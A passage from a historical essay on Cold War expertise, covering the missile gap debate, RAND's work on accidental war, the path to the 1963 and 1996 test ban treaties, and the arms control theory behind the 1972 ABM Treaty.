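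Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gives a more dramatic figure in his memoirs. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield quotes him as writing that the new estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ones. Belfield dates this discovery to the estimate of 7 June, but that estimate gave 50 to 100 launchers. The sharp reduction came in the estimate of 21 September. Its declassified text, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), does not contain Ellsberg's number either. The agencies thought Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers, or four or more, and Navy intelligence doubted that it had any.

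Ellsberg's figure of four Soviet missiles may be close to the truth, but the agencies were less certain than he remembered. By their estimates, America's forty missiles gave it a lead of between 1.6 and 4 to one, not the ten to one that Ellsberg's figure implies. He was still right that the United States was ahead.

### Belfield's argument about mistaken races

The missile gap is Belfield's second main example of a mistaken race, after the Allied fear of a German atomic bomb. He also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and made only 93 in total.

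Belfield believes experts at RAND and elsewhere helped bring forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. He is more interested in how such able people came to be so sure than in their mathematics. Ellsberg describes working seventy-hour weeks in a building whose lights stayed on all night. He and a colleague, both in their twenties, declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. Analysts talked about little except work and felt they understood the danger better than generals or the president did. After dinner parties, their wives, who had no clearances, moved to another room.

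Secrecy strengthened this confidence. Ellsberg later wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing", because the secret estimates kept him busy with a threat that did not exist. Clearances also gave analysts a reason to discount outsiders, who had not seen the evidence. In June 1961 the Army and Navy set out their dissent in footnotes to the main conclusions, where any cleared reader could find it but Congress and the public could not. Belfield's claim that officials sidelined the two services' doubts is therefore only partly right.

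Belfield's estimate of five years looks too high for the development of the missiles. His timeline includes a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report, so the programme was already well under way. In 1958 Wohlstetter complained that the alarm over Sputnik had only slightly increased bomber and missile production. The fear of a gap more plausibly affected how many missiles the United States later built.

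He also suggests that Washington did harm by the way it revealed the truth. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany four days earlier, and Belfield thinks he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The speech may well have damaged relations, but it cannot have prompted the Soviet Union to build the bomb, because American intelligence had noted Soviet statements about a 100-megaton weapon a month before.

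The United States did not slow its missile programme after learning that the missile gap was imaginary, and this is the best-supported part of Belfield's account. Better intelligence may therefore prevent a mistaken arms race if it arrives early, but do little to stop one once budgets and factories are committed to it.

### Replies to Belfield

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight and had chosen two cases that suited his argument. He conceded that the experts' actions in 1957–1959 were defensible given what they knew. He said he meant the cases as a warning and made no claim about how often such mistakes happen. Governments also underestimate their rivals, as General Groves did with the Soviet atomic bomb.

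A stronger reply is that American forces were vulnerable whatever the missile count. In about 1960, Wohlstetter criticised the idea of a missile gap in his comments on Kennedy's defence speeches (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski). He argued that it compared the two forces before an attack, when the important question was what would survive one. The word "gap" also suggested a temporary problem, but keeping a force safe would take continuing effort as weapons changed.

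This is a better defence of the basing study than of the alarm of the late 1950s. Army intelligence put the reliability of Soviet ICBMs at 40 to 65 per cent. With 10 to 25 launchers, a first salvo would have delivered between 4 and 16 missiles, too few to hit even the 30 home bases in the 1956 plan. The agencies concluded in September 1961 that the Soviet ICBM force was only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. Protecting the bombers and missiles was still sensible, because the Soviet Union was expected to have many more ICBMs within a few years, but there was more time to do it than RAND's analysts thought.

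It is also unfair to blame the strategists for the missile forecasts, which came from the CIA and the armed services. Those agencies had spies, radar and reconnaissance aircraft, and RAND's analysts took their figures as a starting point. But RAND worked mainly for the Air Force, which gave the highest figures and would operate most of the missiles built in response. The Army and Navy, which had less to gain from a buildup, came much closer to the true number. Ellsberg wrote that the new count of Soviet missiles invalidated virtually all the secret studies he had read and worked on. If the analysts had tried their calculations with the Army's figures, they would have seen how much their results depended on which forecast they used.

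### Preventing accidental war

RAND's strategists also worked on the risk of accidental nuclear war. Wohlstetter's team wanted bombers to take off on an ambiguous warning so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground, but this could turn a false alarm into a real war. The team proposed a procedure called fail-safe, in which the bombers would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to continue. The Air Force eventually adopted it.

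Wohlstetter objected to placing Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe because they could not be recalled after launch and would be too exposed there to survive a Soviet attack. He argued that weapons useful only for striking first would tend to provoke a war, but the United States deployed them anyway.

In the late 1950s the political scientist Fred Iklé, the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky studied how someone might set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without permission. Zarate and Sokolski credit them with the idea behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the people guarding a nuclear weapon from arming it until they receive the code from a higher authority. Sensitive steps also require two people to act together.

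In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. Members of Congress had toured bases there in 1960 and come back worried that someone could easily seize a weapon, so the government might have adopted something similar without RAND. But Iklé and his colleagues had worked out a remedy before most officials were looking for one. The United States still uses the locks, which make it much harder for a thief or a rogue officer to set off a weapon but cannot stop a president from ordering an attack because of a false alarm.

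## The nuclear test ban, 1954–1996

RAND's strategists worked from secret estimates that outsiders could not check. Outsiders could more easily study fallout from nuclear tests, because it fell on everybody and a university laboratory could measure it. Scientists without official posts used such measurements to campaign against testing, while government advisers worked on verification, the methods for checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

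### Fallout and Pauling's petition

In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The wind carried fallout over Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, and over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Von Hippel writes that American officials covered up what happened on Rongelap. But the boat returned to Japan with a crew suffering from radiation sickness, and one man died. About half of the radioactivity from tests this large rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, calculated that the United States was greatly understating how much radioactivity its tests released. Gronlund thinks the wide press coverage of his figures added to the public's anger.

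In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling asked thousands of scientists to sign an appeal to end nuclear testing. More than two thousand agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition with 9,235 signatures from around the world. President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists had helped him.

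Eisenhower's complaint was partly fair. Pauling and Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet bomb designer, both pointed out that the explosions turned nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,600 years. They estimated that it would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness. The total was large because it added up a tiny risk to each person over thousands of years. Someone could accept the arithmetic and still think the tests worth the risk. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a detailed history of the negotiations, criticises both Pauling and Edward Teller, who argued for testing, for presenting that choice as a scientific one.

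### The baby-tooth survey

The Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group in St. Louis, tried to supply measurements without taking a side on testing. Many of its members opposed the tests, but the committee never took an official position, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. In December 1958 the committee began collecting baby teeth, an idea it took from the biochemist Herman Kalckar.

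The survey tested baby teeth for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats much like calcium. Cows ate contaminated plants, children drank the milk, and the strontium went into their bones and teeth. Bone slowly replaces its minerals, but the crown of a tooth does not, so the strontium in it reflects what the child consumed while the crown formed. The Committee for Nuclear Information's public booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, describes how volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores to collect background information on each child. The survey gathered almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and about 300,000 by 1970. A federal grant of $197,454 paid for the laboratory.

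The laboratory pooled teeth of the same type and birth year and measured their strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Its head, Harold Rosenthal, reported in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that the level in bottle-fed children's teeth was a fixed multiple of the level in local milk, 0.63 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars. About a third of an incisor's crown forms before birth, when the mother's body keeps out most of the strontium, compared with only a twentieth of a second molar's. Incisors from St. Louis children averaged about 0.45 picocuries per gram of calcium for those born in 1952–1954 and 2.79 for those born in 1957. The average peaked at 10.6 for those born in late 1963 and early 1964.

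These numbers measured exposure, and after more than a decade of work, Rosenthal still said the biological effects of such levels were unknown. But parents learned from the numbers that fallout from tests thousands of miles away was in their children's teeth.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Inside the government, PSAC, the White House science panel, had come to favour a ban for a different reason. In April 1958 it concluded that a halt to testing would preserve an American technical lead for at least several years. But the United States needed a way to detect violations. Distant observers can detect an explosion in the air from its sound waves, radio pulse and radioactive debris. An explosion deep underground traps its debris, so they must rely on its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce similar waves many times a day.

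In 1958, the main method for telling an explosion from an earthquake was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave pushes the ground away from the source at every seismic station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first wave pushes in some directions and pulls in others. A clear pull at even one station therefore rules out an explosion.

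However, the method can't prove that an event was an explosion. Even if every station records a push, the event may be an earthquake whose pulls went in directions where there were no stations. The first movement is also small compared with the waves that follow it, and at a distant station it can disappear in the background noise. Identifying events reliably therefore required many stations fairly close to them, including some inside the Soviet Union.

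### The Conference of Experts

Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to design a monitoring system. They agreed that identifying 90 per cent of earthquakes required clear readings of the first movement from at least five stations. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, explains how this rule determined the size of the network. The Western delegation calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions anywhere in the world would require about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. When the West suggested aiming for five kilotons instead, the Western estimate fell to 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet estimate rose to 130. The Soviet side eventually accepted the Western figure.

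The plan called for 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff. The network would still leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more unidentified each year. Teams would have to visit those sites to look for tunnels, equipment or, if necessary, debris hundreds of feet underground. The Soviet delegates accepted in principle such inspections, which Stalin had refused in 1946.

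Soviet scientists tended to make detection look easy, which would have meant fewer foreigners on Soviet soil. One of them, the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, said that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviet side gave way when the evidence was strong. In one dispute, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of past tests, and the Soviets accepted the Westerners' much shorter detection ranges. Scoville came away believing that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked being caught cheating, and it did resume testing openly in 1961.

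### What the October tests changed

The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single American explosion, Rainier, in September 1957. In October 1958, just before treaty negotiations opened, the United States carried out several more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. The seismic signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and beyond 2,000 kilometres the first movement was harder to see. American seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, weaker signals also meant that each explosion had to be distinguished from many more earthquakes.

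Senior officials discussed the new data on 30 December, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records. PSAC listed five possible responses:

- ban only tests in the atmosphere
- improve the network
- use inspections more cleverly
- allow underground tests below a certain size
- give up on a treaty

It thought technical improvements could restore the system or even make it better. For example, increasing the seismographs at each post from 10 to 100 might make signals stand out about three times as clearly, because averaging the readings of many instruments partly cancels random noise. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data and wanted to negotiate only an atmospheric ban for the time being.

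Jacobson and Stein think that the president's scientific advisers in 1958 may have let their hopes for a more orderly world influence their judgement of what monitoring could do. PSAC had no seismologist until 1962. The advisers knew they were relying on evidence from one explosion, but by December, as one official pointed out, the American public regarded the Geneva report as authoritative. The qualifications had been forgotten, as they had with denaturing in 1946.

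The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, refused to reopen the technical findings. He said either side could produce endless new data to suit its purposes, and he named Teller as a scientist who would. The new data were sound, although his suspicion was understandable. In May 1960 a Soviet scientist admitted at a technical meeting that identifying five-kiloton explosions was still an unsolved problem.

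### Decoupling

In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter, who had written a book with Teller the year before, raised a more awkward problem. He calculated that a bomb would produce a far weaker seismic signal if it hung in the middle of a large enough underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the pressure would spread over a much bigger surface, so the walls would flex and spring back instead of breaking. This is called decoupling, because the cavity partly disconnects the explosion from the rock.

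Hans Bethe, who strongly favoured a test ban, readily accepted that Latter was right. Several American policymakers felt that the theory, if correct, probably ruled out a ban on underground tests. In 1962 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that a country could hide explosions well above 10 kilotons this way under the monitoring system the West was then proposing.

The American research effort favoured the sceptics. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for a series of chemical explosions to test decoupling, which began in a Louisiana salt mine in December 1959, when Project Vela, a larger programme to improve detection, was barely under way. Jacobson and Stein give several innocent reasons for the delay, including Vela's size and the slowness of university contracts. But the government had also put Vela in the Defense Department, which was unenthusiastic about a ban.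 Soviet scientists were no more open-minded and opposed any experiments on decoupling.

### Bargaining over inspections

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested getting round the technical argument by fixing the number of inspections a year. Khrushchev took up the idea in April 1959 but wanted the number to be small and unconnected to how many suspicious events the instruments recorded. The two sides then bargained over figures that had begun as seismologists' estimates.

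| Question | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Stations worldwide to identify 5-kiloton explosions (1958) | 160–170 | 130, then the Western figure |
| Posts in the Soviet Union in the first phase (1960) | 21 | 15 |
| Inspections a year in the Soviet Union (1960–1962) | 12–20, later about 10 or fewer | 3 |

John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a quota and argued that experts should settle the question because it was technical. The State Department called it political. Seismologists could estimate how many explosions a given system would miss, but they had no special authority on how much cheating the United States could tolerate, or on whether that risk was worse than continuing without a treaty.

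The science also advanced faster than the negotiations. The American demand for 12 to 20 inspections applied to events above an agreed size, and American officials usually assumed that 60 to 100 such events a year in the Soviet Union would go unidentified. Vela's research later lowered that estimate to 10 to 15, so the United States had been asking for about enough inspections to visit every one. The West reduced its demand in August 1962, but it still wanted several times as many inspections as the Soviet Union had offered.

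### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

That same month the United States and Britain proposed two treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all but underground tests. The American negotiators who went to Moscow in July 1963 still had instructions to try for the full ban first. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The parties could watch for such tests without monitoring posts or inspections on each other's territory.

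The result was close to what the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for in December 1958. Khrushchev had rejected an atmospheric ban in 1959 because it would not stop the development of new weapons, and PSAC had predicted the same. By 1963, this limitation was an advantage in Washington. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the limited treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground (Cameron 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

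On the Soviet side, Sakharov used his position inside the weapons programme to argue for restraint. At a meeting in 1961 he told Khrushchev that most of the large tests planned for that year were unnecessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and the tests went ahead. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that in 1962 he urged the minister in charge of the bomb programme to take up the earlier American idea of a ban that excluded underground tests. This advice was much easier to accept, because such a ban would not require the Soviet Union to allow inspections and its weapons designers could go on working. The advice may have helped, but the idea had been under discussion for years, and Khrushchev had other reasons to want an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis.

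### Who deserves the credit

When Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, the committee's chairman, Gunnar Jahn, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about without the work of a scientist like Pauling (Abrams, 2000, *Linus Pauling*). The prize is weak evidence of his influence, since the treaty had made it easier for the committee to choose him, according to the Nobel Prize's *Linus Pauling*.

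Washington University credits early results from the tooth survey, along with a federal health study, with helping to persuade President Kennedy. The most alarming results came too late to influence him. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports a fiftyfold rise for children born in 1963, but children lose their first incisors at about six, so those teeth reached the laboratory years after the treaty. By 1963 researchers had published figures for children born up to 1957, which already showed a roughly fourteenfold rise since 1949.

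The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Cameron summarises, explains the treaty with little reference to scientists. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and try to change its borders, and this fear led to the crises over Berlin. A country that signed the treaty would find it much harder to develop a bomb. In Trachtenberg's view, the two superpowers tacitly agreed that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States also promised to keep a large force in Germany more or less permanently.

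This accounts well for the timing and for Khrushchev's change of mind. It does not explain why the treaty left out underground tests, since a full ban would have restrained West Germany at least as well. Arguments about verification explain that omission. It also does not explain why the superpowers had a test ban ready. The public had been demanding one since Bravo, and diplomats and scientists had spent five years drafting treaties, the last of them two months before the Cuban crisis. The scientists probably did not cause the agreement of 1963, but without them Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had to look for another way to settle their differences over Germany, and fallout would have continued longer.

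The treaty did reduce that danger. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached a monthly peak of 38 picocuries per gram of calcium in June 1963 and had fallen to about 9 by 1967. The level then stopped falling, and Rosenthal inferred that something was still adding strontium to the environment. France and China had not signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons.

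### The monitoring stations of 1986

In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disputes over verification held up ratification until 1990. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end testing altogether and stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. The Reagan administration refused to join him. That October, at a Copenhagen celebration of Niels Bohr's centenary, Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an independent group could verify the Soviet halt.

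Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, took up the idea. The seismologist Charles Archambeau recruited a team from the University of California, San Diego. In July 1986 the team set up the first of three stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It was running nine months after the conversation in Copenhagen, though the superpowers had failed for years to agree on posts inside the Soviet Union. Two years later, each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, as Cochran, Velikhov and others had suggested. The experiment showed that seismic readings could verify the 150-kiloton limit, and both countries ratified the 1974 treaty.

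Von Hippel, who took part, writes that the stations excited supporters of a ban in Congress, which pressed two administrations to negotiate and in 1992 imposed a moratorium on American tests. Gorbachev made the stations possible, and by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so Congress might have acted anyway. But the stations removed an old objection to a ban, that Moscow would never allow American instruments near its test site.

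### The comprehensive treaty

Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, and some American opponents revived the argument that a country could hide small tests in a large cavity. Gronlund writes that seismologists debunked it. Bethe had accepted the physics decades earlier, so the argument's weakness was more likely practical, because a country would have to dig an enormous hole in secret and trust it to work. In 1995 the Pentagon's Jason advisers found no technical reason for the United States to stay out of a permanent ban, provided that it could withdraw if it needed to test for its "supreme national interest". Gronlund believes this finding strongly influenced President Clinton, who signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

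The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Von Hippel reports that 177 states had ratified it by March 2024, but of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only France and Britain had. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The United States, China, Russia and Israel have signed, which in von Hippel's view obliges them not to test unless they formally renounce their signatures. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. As of March 2024, India and Pakistan had last tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2017.

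## Arms control theory and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1958–1972

While diplomats were bargaining over test inspections, a group of American academics worked out a general theory of which weapons hostile countries should jointly limit. Their strangest conclusion was that a country could make nuclear war more likely by defending its cities. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which left their cities almost undefended against each other's missiles.

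### Why defending cities could be dangerous

RAND's strategists had judged American forces by what would survive an attack. The arms control theorists applied this reasoning to both sides. If vulnerable bombers made American commanders quick to fire, vulnerable missiles would do the same to Soviet commanders, which would endanger Americans. The theory seemed to imply that the United States should neither aim at Soviet missiles nor defend its own cities, even if it could. Most senior officers found the theory odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes in *The emergence of cooperation*.

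Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so neither country has a good reason to strike. Now one of them builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads. If its rival strikes first with all 1,000, 900 still get through. But if the defended country strikes first, it faces only 100 warheads in reply and might stop them all. The defence is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first.

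The rival can work this out too. In a crisis, it has to consider that its opponent might survive a war by striking first, and that its own warheads may be useful only if it fires them early. Both sides then have more reason to shoot first, even if neither wants a war. In calmer times, the rival can restore its position by expanding its arsenal to 2,000 warheads, so that 200 survive an attack and 100 get past the defence.

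Whether the rival can afford this depends on relative costs. In the table below, which uses invented prices, a warhead with its share of a missile costs $10 million, an interceptor $5 million and a decoy $0.5 million. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target, so the defender fires two at every object to let only 9 per cent through.

| Attacker adds | Attacker's cost | Defender must add | Defender's cost |
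|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | $10 million | 2 interceptors | $10 million |
| One decoy that radar cannot tell from a warhead | $0.5 million | 2 interceptors | $10 million |
| One warhead, when ten cities each need their own interceptors | $10 million | 20 interceptors | $100 million |

The defender can build enough interceptors to match the attacker's warheads, but not its decoys. A light balloon works as a decoy because space has no air to slow it down, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender could wait for the atmosphere to separate them, but by then only interceptors near the target have time to reach the warhead, so every city needs its own interceptors.

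These results depend on the prices. If interceptors cost less than $250,000 each, decoys would no longer be cost-effective for the attacker. The real figures were very uncertain. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer and former science adviser to President Kennedy, admitted in Time's *THE ABM* (1969) that analysts lacked vital data, so they picked plausible numbers "to make whatever point serves our purpose".

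The objection to defending cities does not apply to missile silos. Defending silos protects a country's ability to retaliate, and it can succeed even if many warheads get through.

### The seminar and the books

Wiesner had come to these views by studying defence as staff director of the Gaither study in 1957. He concluded that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of Americans however much the country spent on protection, as long as the Soviet Union was willing to match the effort. From about 1960, he and Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, took part in a joint Harvard-MIT faculty seminar on arms control.

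In the autumn of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. Donald Brennan edited an enlarged version, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, which sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, unprecedented for such a specialised work. Two other founding books appeared in 1961: *Strategy and Arms Control*, by Schelling and Morton Halperin, and *The Control of the Arms Race*, by the Australian scholar Hedley Bull.

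Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive if it came, or cheaper to prepare for (quoted in McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). Disarmament was only one way of doing this, and an agreement could leave both arsenals as large as before. This broader aim helped keep the group together. Some members thought conflicting national interests caused wars and others blamed the weapons, but they could usually agree on what to do next.

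Several members soon had government jobs. Wiesner went to the White House in 1961, the year Kennedy created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Halperin later worked in the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara came to think that each side built weapons in response to the other's, which he called an "action-reaction phenomenon".

### Pugwash and the Soviet scientists

The theory was of little use unless Soviet leaders accepted it too, and RAND analysts noted in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners showed no interest in it. The theorists' best way to reach Soviet leaders was through the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that Einstein endorsed shortly before his death in 1955. Scientists from both blocs held the first meeting in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. They came as individuals, so they could try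 out ideas that their governments had not approved.

At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. That November the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor missile. In 1965 a smaller Soviet-American group began a decade of meetings under the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

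Soviet leaders rebuffed President Johnson when he first proposed limits on missile defence, but by 1971 such limits were their top priority. Von Hippel partly credits the scientists' discussions for this change, citing a draft report in which Millionshchikov traced the ABM Treaty and other agreements to those discussions. Millionshchikov was praising his own group, but the timing fits his claim reasonably well, because Soviet writers began to discuss changes in military doctrine in 1964 and 1965.

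Adler himself lists other Soviet motives, including the American lead in technology, the wish to secure equal status with the United States, and the hope of saving money. A government that expects to lose a race in missile defence can want to stop it without any theory of stability. The meetings probably made the American proposal easier to understand, but there is little evidence that they changed what Soviet leaders wanted.

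### The fight over Sentinel

According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, inside advisers had successfully opposed two earlier American systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. But in 1967 Johnson decided to deploy a light missile defence called Sentinel, although his science advisers told him that an enemy could easily counter it and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. Rathjens and Kaysen point to Johnson's fear that Republicans would use the lack of a missile defence against him in the 1968 election. He also had some support from a task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), a Pentagon advisory panel, which had found rapid deployment feasible and thought that an upgraded system could be effective against China and possibly the Soviet Union.

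In March 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, both government advisers, made the argument publicly in Scientific American. They explained how any country able to build intercontinental missiles could also equip them with decoys and other devices to confuse or blind the defenders' radars. Members of Congress could follow their explanation without secret briefings.

Many of them became interested because the Pentagon planned to put long-range interceptors in the suburbs of cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Each one carried a nuclear warhead about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Mack, a critic who worked with colleagues at the University of Washington, found the exact sites by writing to local newspapers and city officials. By early summer 1968 he could tell his congressman that at least seven of the first ten were very close to population centres. Residents feared an accidental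 explosion and protested.

In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, moved the interceptors away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and made the defence of missile silos its main purpose. This removed suburban residents' complaint and much of the theorists' objection. The Federation of American Scientists (1969), which the younger atomic scientists had founded after the war, opposed the new plan within a week. The scientists had some reason to be suspicious, because Safeguard used the same components as Sentinel and many defence officials saw it as a first step towards something bigger.

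Scientists then testified against Safeguard in Senate hearings. Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence or advised on it part-time disagreed with him. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

### How a lost vote led to a treaty

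The opponents lost the vote, but its closeness changed the Pentagon's position. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes officials who wanted stability from those who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted stability and a quick ban on missile defences. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build, and wanted all twelve Safeguard sites.

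By the autumn of 1969, Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future. They began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had allowed. In April 1970 the United States proposed a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviet side accepted this in principle at once.

Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. When the Senate seemed willing to fund more defences for missile fields, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The American negotiators later reduced this to two for one. The Pentagon then proposed thousands of small interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviet Union kept its single site around Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected this because they thought the Soviet Union would accept only equality.

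Nixon also needed an agreement, because by late 1970 he had little to show on Vietnam or China. Cameron describes how the White House sped up the arms talks to give voters evidence of progress. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two missile defense sites. In 1974 they reduced this to one site with up to 100 interceptors. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side.

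The advantage camp won two concessions in the ABM Treaty. Both countries could continue research and some testing, and either could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. As a result, the advantage camp saw the treaty as a pause that would last until American technology and politics improved, while the stability camp believed it was a permanent ban.

### Adler's claim and Cameron's objection

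Adler argues that an American epistemic community created the shared idea behind the treaty. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to base their expectations on theories. American experts developed one, their government adopted it as a negotiating position, and it spread to the Soviet Union. Schelling gave a similar account in March 1969. He told a House committee that the safety of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and designing agreements. He attributed this change partly to new technology and partly to a decade of writing, hearings and negotiations.

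Cameron thinks the search for stability explains too little. In his view, the superpowers were trying to contain threats to their dominance. The Berlin crises led to the test ban. The spread of nuclear weapons led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, after McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon build a bomb. The superpowers reached that treaty by compromising over West Germany's role in NATO's nuclear planning, and the compromise owed little to Schelling. The backlash against the Vietnam War then left Nixon unable to outbuild the Soviet Union. He privately doubted the 1972 agreements but used the arms controllers' language to present them to Congress.

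Cameron is more convincing about why leaders wanted agreements. But domestic pressure alone does not explain why this one restricted missile defences, since a president who needed a diplomatic success could have sought many kinds of deal. Adler's claim holds up to this extent, because Rogers and Smith had been asking for a ban on these defences on grounds of stability before Laird and Packard found it useful, so the proposal was ready when the politics changed.

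Critics in the Senate, however, mainly attacked Safeguard as expensive and unlikely to work. These were the scientists' more ordinary arguments, so the theory probably did not sway the Senate. Suburban fears cannot explain the tied vote either, since Nixon had already moved the sites. The remaining explanations are the anti-war mood and the technical testimony. Because the Senate was evenly split, the testimony could have mattered by persuading only a few senators. If the first phase had passed easily, Laird would have had much less reason to settle for two sites.

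The historian Benjamin Wilson is harsher about the arms controllers. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he argues that they served weapons contractors and the military, dismissed disarmament as utopian and always called for more weapons research. He says they often used the idea of stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. The missile defence debate fits his argument poorly, because most of the scientists involved opposed a major weapons programme. In Maurer's account, it was also Laird and Packard who insisted on continued testing, while the stability camp had argued for a complete ban.

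### What survived the treaty

Wilson's criticism applies better to what the 1972 agreements left out. The launcher freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 independently aimed warheads on multiple-warhead missiles when the agreement expired in 1977. These missiles undermined the stability the theorists wanted. If it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, an attacker with single-warhead missiles must use two of them to destroy one enemy missile, whereas one missile with ten warheads can destroy five.

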